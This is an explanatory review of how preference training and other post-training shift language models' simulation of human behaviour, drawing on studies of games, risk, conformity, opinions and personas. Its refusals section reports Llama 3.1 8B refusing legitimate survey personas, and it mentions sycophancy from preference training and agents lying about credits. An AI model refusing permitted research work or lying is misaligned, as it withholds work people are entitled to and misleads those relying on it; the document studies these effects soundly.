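Readers are poor at telling which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the written reasoning of two models on simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants saw a sentence from the reasoning and had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had identified the correct answer by removing each earlier sentence in turn and letting the model rewrite the later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

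The wording of a model's reasoning may not show which steps affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two sentences from one solution in which a model appears to check its work. The first made no difference to the chance of the model reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models acting as judges also scored well below the achievable maximum at finding the steps that mattered.

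Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for the failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with a fluent justification. They expect it to be especially strong in policy discussions, where the outcome arrives too late to expose a mistake. It is one reason why believability is a weak standard for validation. They propose an index to measure it:

FF = 1 − AUC(S → V)

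S is a reader's rating, from 0 to 1, of how plausible a decision and its justification seem. V is 1 if the decision is valid and 0 otherwise. Validity is judged by something other than the text, such as the simulation's rules or whether the agent responds sensibly when its circumstances change. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half.

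For example, suppose a reader rates the plausibility of two valid decisions at 0.9 and 0.6, and of two invalid ones at 0.8 and 0.4. The valid decision has the higher rating in three of the four valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and the index is 0.25. A reader who always rated valid decisions higher would score 0 on the index, and one who did no better than guessing would score about 0.5. A score above 0.5 would mean that invalid decisions tended to seem more plausible than valid ones.

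The index is only a proposal, and Taillandier and colleagues have not measured it. It also depends on the order of the ratings, not their level, so it can miss gullibility. A reader who rated every valid decision 0.99 and every invalid one 0.98 would get a perfect score of 0 but would probably believe them all.

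## Why does alignment training change how a model simulates people?

Alignment training favours replies that raters approve of, and even a mild preference among them can greatly change how a model behaves.

### From raters' choices to a reward

Suppose the health ministry asks people to come for a vaccine on Friday, and two possible replies are "Of course, I'll be there" and "Stop writing to me". Raters are asked to compare them as replies from an assistant, not to judge which one a distrustful warehouse worker would send, so they will usually prefer the first.

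Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores of two replies, a and b, to the raters' choices:

share of raters who prefer a = exp(r(a)) ÷ [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r is the reward. Equal rewards mean that raters are evenly split, and a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the reply with the higher reward. Raters may have different standards, but most methods use only the pooled comparisons, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. A 73% majority would therefore produce the same reward gap whether every rater leans slightly towards one reply or about a quarter of them firmly prefer the other.

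### How the reward tilts the base model

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, the model would always give the highest-scoring reply, even if only 51% of raters preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

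maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, y is a reply, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and π(y) is its probability after training. E[r(y)] is the trained model's average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's replies. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the two models diverge. β is the weight of the penalty, so a small β allows large changes.

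At the best solution, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every reply. If it were higher for one reply than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Solving for π(y) gives the trained distribution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

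In an invented example, a base model playing residents of Rosa's town complies willingly with the ministry's request 40% of the time, complies reluctantly 35% of the time and defies it 25% of the time. The rewards for these responses are 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Base model | Reward | exp(r/β) | Base × exp(r/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing compliance | 40% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 71% |
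| Reluctant compliance | 35% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Defiance | 25% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 6% |

Defiance, the rarest response, shrinks most, to about a quarter of its original share, while reluctant compliance falls to about two-thirds. The raters' preference behind this change is fairly mild, since a reward gap of 1 means 27% of them would choose the defiant reply over the willing one.

Defiance becomes less common because its reward is low, not because it is rare. If the rewards for defiance and willing compliance were swapped, defiance would rise to 58%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) also note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two replies with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Shapira and colleagues expect that rarer behaviours will tend to have lower rewards in practice, because they include retaliation and others that raters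 would not endorse.

Training can increase compliance even if raters don't reward compliance itself. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which starts from the same formula, a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-reward replies. If raters like politeness, and polite replies to the ministry mostly accept the vaccine, acceptance will rise too. The shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the trait's share of the base model's replies. This is 0.25 when the base model is evenly split and 0.09 when 90% of its replies have the trait, so training can move the average most on questions that divide the base model.

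### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, a trained model virtually disregards a minority preference, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse." *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how strongly training can amplify a majority's preference. If a share p of raters prefers one of two replies, the trained probability of that reply is proportional to π₀(y) × p^(1/β), where π₀(y) is the reply's probability before this training and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100.

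If the base model gives both replies equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, a model trained with β at 0.1 gives the first reply 99.9999% of the time. With β at 0.01, the model gives the first reply 98% of the time even if only 51% of raters prefer it. In the vaccine example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise willing compliance from 71% to 99.4%.

These figures describe the result of ideal training, which real training usually doesn't reach. However, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity follows from the objective itself, so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to the collapsed distribution.

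The starting model can also cause collapse. Xiao and colleagues show that it can do so even if the reward model represents raters perfectly and β is 1. If the starting model gives two replies 90% and 10% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the second, the trained model still gives the first reply 79% of the time. The closer the starting probabilities are to 0 and 100%, the less the raters' preferences affect the result. In tests with two small models, the starting probabilities were often close to these extremes, possibly because the replies differed in length. A reply's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so a long reply tends to be much less likely than a short one.

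Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. want models to reflect the full range of raters' preferences, but a policy simulation needs to predict what people would do. If 73% of raters prefer the willing reply to the defiant one, a model that matched their preferences perfectly would reproduce that 73%, even though the share of people in the town who would comply may be different.

### Is the reward the main cause?

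The earlier training on examples of good replies could also narrow a model's behaviour. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity each training stage removes. They used Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers published versions from the intermediate stages. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

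The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The Think version learned from two other models' worked reasoning, while the Instruct version learned from examples drawn from a broader range of sources.

| Version | Example replies | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

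Most of the loss of diversity came from training on examples, before any training on preferences. Versions that skipped the examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The reward formula therefore cannot fully explain the loss, at least for this model.

This is weaker evidence against the formula than it may seem, because the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, not replies that raters liked, and had no KL penalty. Training on preference pairs is a closer test. It lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct version but only 4 in Think, which had much less diversity left by then. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that diversity fell at every stage in an earlier model, OLMo 2, so the pattern seems to depend on the training recipe.

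Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. Losing wrong answers improves a chatbot, but a simulated population may need them because people make mistakes.

### Base and aligned models in repeated games

Less varied replies do not necessarily make a model worse at predicting people. Shapira and colleagues tested prediction directly with 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The pairs came from 23 model families, and the test covered 10,050 human decisions in four types of repeated game:

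- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. The participant accepts or rejects each offer (1,788 decisions).
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product of uncertain quality in each of 20 rounds, and the participant decides whether to buy it (3,180 decisions).
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals, and the participant can accept, reject or trade with someone else (1,182 decisions).
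- In repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time in each of 10 rounds, and a table fixes what each combination pays. The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes (3,900 decisions).

For each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game up to that point. They recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how well these correlated with what people did. They judged the model with the higher correlation to be the better predictor.

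| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In bargaining, for example, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B correlated with human decisions at 0.39, while those of the aligned version correlated at −0.27. The aligned model tended to assign higher acceptance probabilities to offers that people rejected.

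The 235 comparisons are about half of the possible 480. The researchers excluded a pair from a game if either model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won 380 to 100. Many of the models are closely related (32 of the 120 pairs are versions of Qwen), so the comparisons are not fully independent. However, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

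Prompt format does not explain the result. Aligned models normally receive prompts in a chat format, and base models receive plain text. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format.

Persona prompts did not make aligned models predict people as well as their base models either. The researchers told models to act as someone inexperienced, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional, and tried other wordings, such as asking the model to predict what a participant had decided. Across ten prompt versions in bargaining and negotiation, base models predicted better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. With the selfish persona, they did better in 100 comparisons and worse in 6. Binz and colleagues similarly found that adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt barely improved predictions of that person's choices,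 for base or aligned models.

The gap also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In negotiation it rose from 0.35 to 0.43, and in matrix games from 0.04 to 0.11.

### Where aligned models predict better

Aligned models predicted people's choices better than base models when there were no earlier rounds to consider. Shapira and colleagues compared 71 pairs of base and aligned models on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. The aligned model did better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. In choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7, aligned models led by 62 pairs to 28. They also led in the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), although only the bargaining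 lead was statistically significant. From the second round onwards, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

The one-shot result calls for some caution because the study's appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model in these games. Those values are hard to reconcile with a filter that should have removed pairs in which both models scored below 0.3. The correlations for lotteries are much higher, but aligned models did not always predict lottery choices better. The base model did so in all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion parameters or more.

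Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative theories of how people should act from descriptive theories of how they do act. They argue that alignment makes a model more normative, so it simulates people better when they behave roughly as they should and worse when they don't. A player facing a single simple choice has no one to punish and no reputation to protect, but after several rounds the same player may reject a reasonable offer because the previous one was insulting.

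The one-shot games provide some support. The researchers calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, and the aligned models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28).

But "normative" covers two standards here. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players betray each other at equilibrium, whereas raters supposedly favour cooperation, so rater approval does not obviously explain a shift towards equilibrium. Training on correct answers is a likely additional cause. Binz and colleagues suggest that such training may overwrite the mental shortcuts and biases that people rely on. In the vaccine simulation, a model trained for approval might make Rosa's agent too cooperative, while one trained for correctness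 might make it weigh the pros and cons more carefully than Rosa would.

The reversals count against a simpler explanation, that further training damages the model in general, because a model damaged in that way should do worse everywhere, including on lotteries. Training could still have made the model worse at using long histories. Later rounds come with longer histories, so this would produce much the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether base models are better at modelling the opponent, at using the history or at handling unfamiliar sequences of play.

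### Limits of the games study

All 120 pairs are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest commercial models are missing because their developers have not released the base versions. The trend with size suggests that the gap would not disappear in larger models, but nobody outside the companies can check this on the commercial ones.

The study also tested whether models predict people's choices, rather than how the models themselves play. The models saw a history that a real person had helped to create, whereas an agent in a simulation creates its own, and its early choices affect the later ones. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the predictions. If a model's acceptance probabilities were all 20 points too high, its correlation would not change, but a vaccine simulation that used the model would badly overstate uptake.

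The human participants played against language models. The researchers did not tell them this in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in the matrix games they told them that the opponent might be a person or a machine. The participants were therefore reacting to a language model's offers and messages, which may differ from a human opponent's.

### Do other comparisons agree?

Binz and colleagues found that further training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every area they examined, including individual decisions. Their data cover 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Like Shapira and colleagues, they found signs that the problem is not fading. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew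 from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

Different scoring may explain part of the disagreement over one-off choices. Binz and colleagues scored the probability the model gave to each human response, which penalises overconfidence. A model that ranks lotteries correctly but predicts 99% when 70% of people choose an option can do well on correlation and badly on this measure.

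In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about aligned models. They asked models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A perfect match scored 100, and a prediction no better than an even spread over the answers scored 0. Aligned models with more than 10 billion parameters consistently beat their base models. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 before alignment and 27.6 after it.

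The advantage depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the options. Across 13 pairs of models, alignment raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Above that level, alignment made predictions worse. A town where 45% of people refuse a vaccine is well above it, with an entropy of 0.99.

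Hu and colleagues also separated two effects of alignment. The first added 6.46 points, probably because aligned models follow instructions better, and the second, a loss of variety in the models' answers, subtracted 1.74 points. The net effect was positive, but the researchers did not ask the models to act as individuals. Aligned models gave percentages for the whole group, such as "Option A: 30%", and the researchers read the base models' percentages from their word probabilities.

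In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference in task explains much of the conflict in the literature. In what they call emulation, a model answers many times as an individual, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. They tested three pairs of models both ways on 59 economic questions from a US survey.

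For each task, they calculated the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the results were:

| Task | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 27% | 43% |
| Estimation | 22% | 19% |

Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs. Aligned models were better at estimation in two, and the smallest pair was nearly tied. An aligned model may therefore correctly estimate that 45% of a town would refuse a vaccine and still fail to produce 45% refusals when it plays the residents one by one. Policy simulations with agents depend on emulation, so high estimation scores are weak evidence that the agents will behave realistically.

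But the base models were far from accurate. An even spread over the answers would also have been off by 27%, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons on this measure. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for near misses, they beat the even spread in 20 of 21. The study covers one subject and a 2019 survey, and another language model sorted the free-text answers into categories.

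Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an aligned model asked to play Rosa may be playing a helpful assistant who is playing Rosa, so the same assistant character shapes every persona. They also consider a simpler explanation, that training only makes the model's output less random, but raising the randomness of the aligned models' word choices did not restore the lost variety. Binz and colleagues also found that lost randomness could not be the whole explanation. Neither result shows that a single assistant character is responsible.

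## In which directions do aligned agents depart from people?

Grief-Albert and colleagues suspect that an aligned model plays a helpful assistant who is playing Rosa. If so, its agents should be more cooperative, agreeable and honest than people are. Some agents are, but others cooperate far less than people do, and a detailed persona can make an agent more extreme than the person it represents. Most studies of these differences tested only aligned models, so they cannot separate the effects of alignment from those of the original training text.

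### Cooperation and fairness

Findings on cooperation conflict. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating in repeated prisoner's dilemmas even when the other player betrayed them in up to 30% of rounds. Other researchers found models that never forgave a betrayal, or that greedily used up a shared resource.

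Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The choices had neutral names such as "Option J", so a model could not simply react to the word "cooperate". These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Developer | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
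| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two small Haiku models | 39.3–39.8% |
| Anthropic | Four larger models | 69.0–71.5% |

People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once, near the middle of the models' range, but the comparison is rough because the models played repeated games. The last of ten rounds is a closer comparison because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. People's cooperation usually falls to between 10 and 20% by that round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine and never in round ten.

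Some models were about as fair as people in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. People offer 40% on average. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50%, but OpenAI's newest models offered less.

Suppose a water company wants to know whether an appeal to save water would work in a drought, or whether it needs a hosepipe ban. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 would probably make the appeal look sufficient, while agents running on GPT-5 Nano would make it look useless. A team that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini halfway through the project might conclude that public spirit had collapsed. Personas could narrow these differences, since Affonso's models played without them.

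Affonso attributes the differences to how each developer trains its models, because a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did. This is plausible, but developers also use different training text, and the study included no base models.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied Llama 3 8B, a small aligned model that betrayed the other player in almost every round when asked for an immediate action. They measured its probability of cooperating after each of its 32 layers. This probability rose to 95% near the end, then dropped to 39% in the final layer. All four models in their experiments were aligned, so the results do not show whether this lean towards cooperation came from the training text or from alignment.

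Three larger aligned models cooperated in every round when they had to name an action without reasoning first. They stopped doing so when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Agents in a policy simulation may likewise obey a rule more often if the prompt calls the choice "comply" instead of "option B".

### Agreement with other speakers

Language-model agents may conform to a group less than people do, even though chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users and other agents' messages take the place of the user's in a simulation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment with three models. Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched a fourth, and then the model answered. The models went along with the group in at most 0.9% of trials,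 compared with about a third of the time for people in the original experiment.

This changed when the prompt described the task as a replication of the Asch experiment. One model, gpt-oss-120B, then followed the group in 83.3% of trials, often after stating the correct answer. It seems to have produced the result that appears in textbooks. A prompt that mentions a study of vaccine hesitancy could similarly lead a model to produce the hesitancy described in its training data.

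Matching lines has an obvious right answer, unlike forming an opinion about a vaccine. Wu and colleagues mention a large social-network simulation in which agents conformed more than people do. Conformity also depends on the persona. When the experiment was named, Llama 3.3 70B gave in 0.4% of the time without a persona and 46.2% of the time after a sentence describing it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony.

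Agents that agree too readily would exaggerate the effect of a health campaign if the ministry's supporters do most of the talking, and would exaggerate the damage from a rumour if the ministry's opponents do. Agents that stick to the facts would understate the damage from the rumour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why preference training is a likely cause of excessive agreement, but Bose did not test any base models.

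### Choices under risk

Evading tax, smuggling and taking a medicine that may have side effects are all gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. It compared their answers with those of a hypothetical player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payout.

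Among the leading commercial and open models, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like this player, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which answer without long reasoning, had correlations below 0.5. People's choices barely correlated with the player's (0.14), partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to ignore the average payout. Still, the conversational models were not good stand-ins for people. None of these models' choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42, and the order and wording of the options influenced the conversational models more than they influenced people.

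Agents that maximise their payout could distort an estimate of how audits affect tax evasion. Suppose a plumber can save $1,000 in tax by hiding income, but must repay it plus a $3,000 fine if audited. At an audit rate of 5%, hiding the income costs 0.05 × $4,000 = $200 on average, so a payout-maximising agent will cheat. It will still cheat at 20%, when the average cost is $800, and stop once the rate passes 25%. If every simulated plumber behaved this way, raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% would not reduce evasion, and a further rise to 30% would end it. Real plumbers differ in honesty and in how much risk they will accept, and few know the audit rate, so they would probably respond more gradually. The simulation would overstate evasion when audits are rare and misjudge the benefit of almost any increase.

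Models also lack some human weaknesses. People often carry on with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. In experiments, such earlier spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose found practically no such effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition. A simulation might therefore overstate the popularity of a subsidy for scrapping recently bought diesel cars.

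An agent's choices depend partly on how the prompt presents a risk. When Ge and colleagues replaced the percentages with a list of past outcomes, all the leading models chose more like people, especially the conversational ones. Rosa's agent may react differently to "2% of patients get a fever" than to a list of outcomes for 50 neighbours, one of whom had a fever.

To find the cause, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models. The difference came from training for mathematical reasoning. They saw no systematic effect from training on people's preferences, and suspect that the effect arises earlier, when the models are trained on example replies. These comparisons show which kind of further training matters, but not how the base models would have chosen.

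Training on preferences may create a different distortion. Affonso cites a study of moral decisions in which this training strengthened the base models' biases. Omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting, was 45 percentage points in the trained models and 5 in people. If this bias carried over to vaccines, agents would give side effects too much weight relative to the disease, and the simulation would overstate refusal.

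### Socially approved opinions

The idea that alignment moves a model's opinions to the left dates from 2023 and 2024. Wu and colleagues cite several studies that support it, including *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023). The models in those studies are long out of date, so newer tests are better evidence.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) simulated 5,441 Americans with two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1 mini. Each persona listed eight characteristics, including race, age, party and church attendance. They compared the models' answers to ten questions with those of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The simulated answers still leaned towards the socially approved option, such as more public spending to help people pay for health insurance.

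For every question with a clear socially approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so the study cannot fully distinguish social desirability bias from left-wing bias. Either bias would make a simulation overstate support for a refugee centre or a gun law and understate the protests against it.

Chapala and colleagues think that developers' efforts to suppress stereotypes are largely responsible, but they tested only aligned models. When they worded the question more neutrally and asked what "this respondent" would think, two of the three models gave answers closer to people's. The models may therefore have learned more about unpopular opinions than their usual answers show.

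The comparison of base and aligned models by Grief-Albert and colleagues does not settle whether aligned agents converge on socially acceptable answers, because its main measure counts wrong answers without recording whether they are more socially acceptable. Taillandier and colleagues treat this convergence as a possibility that still needs direct testing, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

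### Dishonest and hostile characters

A simulation of benefit fraud needs agents that cheat convincingly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models act out 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model looked for words, actions and thoughts that did not fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

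S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M the worst single rating and T the number of times the character spoke. A character who spoke four times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 2, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The biggest drop comes with egoists, who put their own interests first without wishing anyone harm. This is especially harmful for policy work because someone who claims benefits while working for cash is much more likely to be an egoist than a villain. The models had the most trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. An agent in a fraud simulation might shout at the inspector instead of forging an invoice as a real fraudster would. The simulation would then understate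 how common fraud is and make checks on claimants look like a waste of money.

Yi and colleagues attribute the result to safety training, but they did not test base models, so this remains a hypothesis. The training text may contribute, since villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers sampled. The judge was also a language model, and its scores may reflect a bias about how villains sound. Aligned models are also not always honest, since some agents in Emergence World lied about their credits.

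### Refusals and missing answers

Sometimes an agent drops its role altogether and declines to answer. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Coherence*, asked five models to complete a questionnaire about the stigma of abortion as 627 different women. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes replied with sentences such as "I cannot create content that promotes or condones abortion." Over three runs it refused at least once for 17.1% of the personas, but the rate varied enormously:

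| Persona | Refused at least once |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 61.2% |
| Some college | 4.2% |
| Very religious | 42.6% |
| Somewhat religious | 7.8% |
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60.0% |
| Aged 19 to 24 | 6.6% |

A researcher who dropped the refusals would lose many of the young, religious and less educated women, whose experience of stigma the questionnaire is meant to capture. Running the model again recovered most of them, and only 17 personas produced no valid answers in any run. The other four models, including GPT-5.4 and a larger Llama, never refused, so using any of them would have avoided the problem. There was no base model for comparison, but the wording of the refusals points clearly to safety training.

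Refusals distort the results more when the policy itself provokes them. Suppose 45 of 100 agents would defy a mask mandate, with or without a fine. If announcing the fine makes 15 of those 45 decline to answer, the program counts 30 defiant agents out of 85, or 35%. The fine appears to have cut defiance by about ten percentage points, although the same 45 agents would still defy the mandate.

Refusal rates can vary between versions of one experiment. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups, a standard test of favouritism. The model refused between 0 and 23.8% of the time, depending on the condition. In the condition with the most refusals, giving the model either of two personas, one agreeable and one sceptical, reduced the rate to 2.5% or less.

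Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for wording with straight apostrophes. The model used curly ones, so the software classified its refusals as unreadable output.

### The average persona

Agents that stay in role may still resemble each other too much. Wu and colleagues use the term "average persona" for a model that gives typical answers and leaves out most of the variation around them. In one game, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people did.

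Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their agents with people. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared variation, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than the people did.

People's average willingness to protest is a poor guide to how many will. In the kind of model the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978, people join a protest once enough others have joined. Suppose one person in a town of 100 will march alone, a second will march if one other does, a third if two others do, and so on. The first marcher brings out the second, and eventually all 100 march. If everyone instead waits for 50 others, the average number they wait for is almost the same, but nobody marches. A simulation whose agents vary too little could therefore miss a protest completely.

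Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost much of its variety after the base stage, mostly during training on example replies. Wu and colleagues trace the average persona to the original training, arguing that predicting text rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. Their explanation is incomplete, because if 10% of writers give a certain answer, a base model minimizes its average error by giving that answer a probability of 10%, not zero. The original text probably does more to distort the portrayal of particular groups, because a model trained on little text by a group's members has to rely on what others write about them.

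Researchers often call the loss of variety "flattening" when it affects identity groups. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) cites *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025).

In the abortion questionnaire, for example, judging oneself and worrying about the judgement of others were only moderately related among real women, with a correlation of 0.42. For GPT-5.4's personas the correlation was 0.84. It fell to 0.47 when Sharma and colleagues controlled for age, race, religion and the other listed characteristics, so these characteristics linked the two feelings far more strongly in the personas than in real women. Four of the five models also gave Black personas more worry about judgement than White ones, the reverse of the pattern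 among real patients. A health service that relied on those models could direct its support to the wrong women.

### Caricatures

Making the personas more distinct can push agents too far the other way. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents from 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US election, and had them reply to the same posts as those users. When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, DeepSeek's replies for Republicans took the Republican side about 45% of the time. With the user's profile and past posts, the figure rose to 95%. For users without a clear leaning, neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

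More information made the agents more consistent, but also more partisan and more abusive in their language. This problem was worse for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones, as *CoMPosT* (2023) had already found with earlier models.

In Bose's experiments, a one-sentence persona decided how an agent responded to a costly request. An agreeable agent always granted it and a sceptical one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. People usually return favours. In a simulation with these agents, a policy that relies on goodwill, such as offering a free health check before an invitation to get vaccinated, would appear to have no effect.

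Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, looked for the persona statements that cause the exaggeration. They turned respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies into personas, then asked the agents to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between agents' ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than the gap in the respondents' ratings. Deleting sentences of the form "You love Joe Biden" or "You hate Donald Trump" removed the extra 15 points. But the agents still attributed every virtue to their own party and every vice to the other until the researchers also deleted party membership from the personas.

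They argue that a survey records what people think about a subject but not how much they care. Someone may hold a firm view of the National Rifle Association and go months without thinking about it, whereas the agent receives that view in every prompt and treats it as an instruction. When half the personas included "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer", agents began to divide over soccer too, especially once most of the political statements had been deleted. Nudo and colleagues instead see exaggeration as a by-product of how developers train the models. Neither team compared base and aligned versions, but the deletions show that the persona's wording accounts for at least part of the exaggeration.

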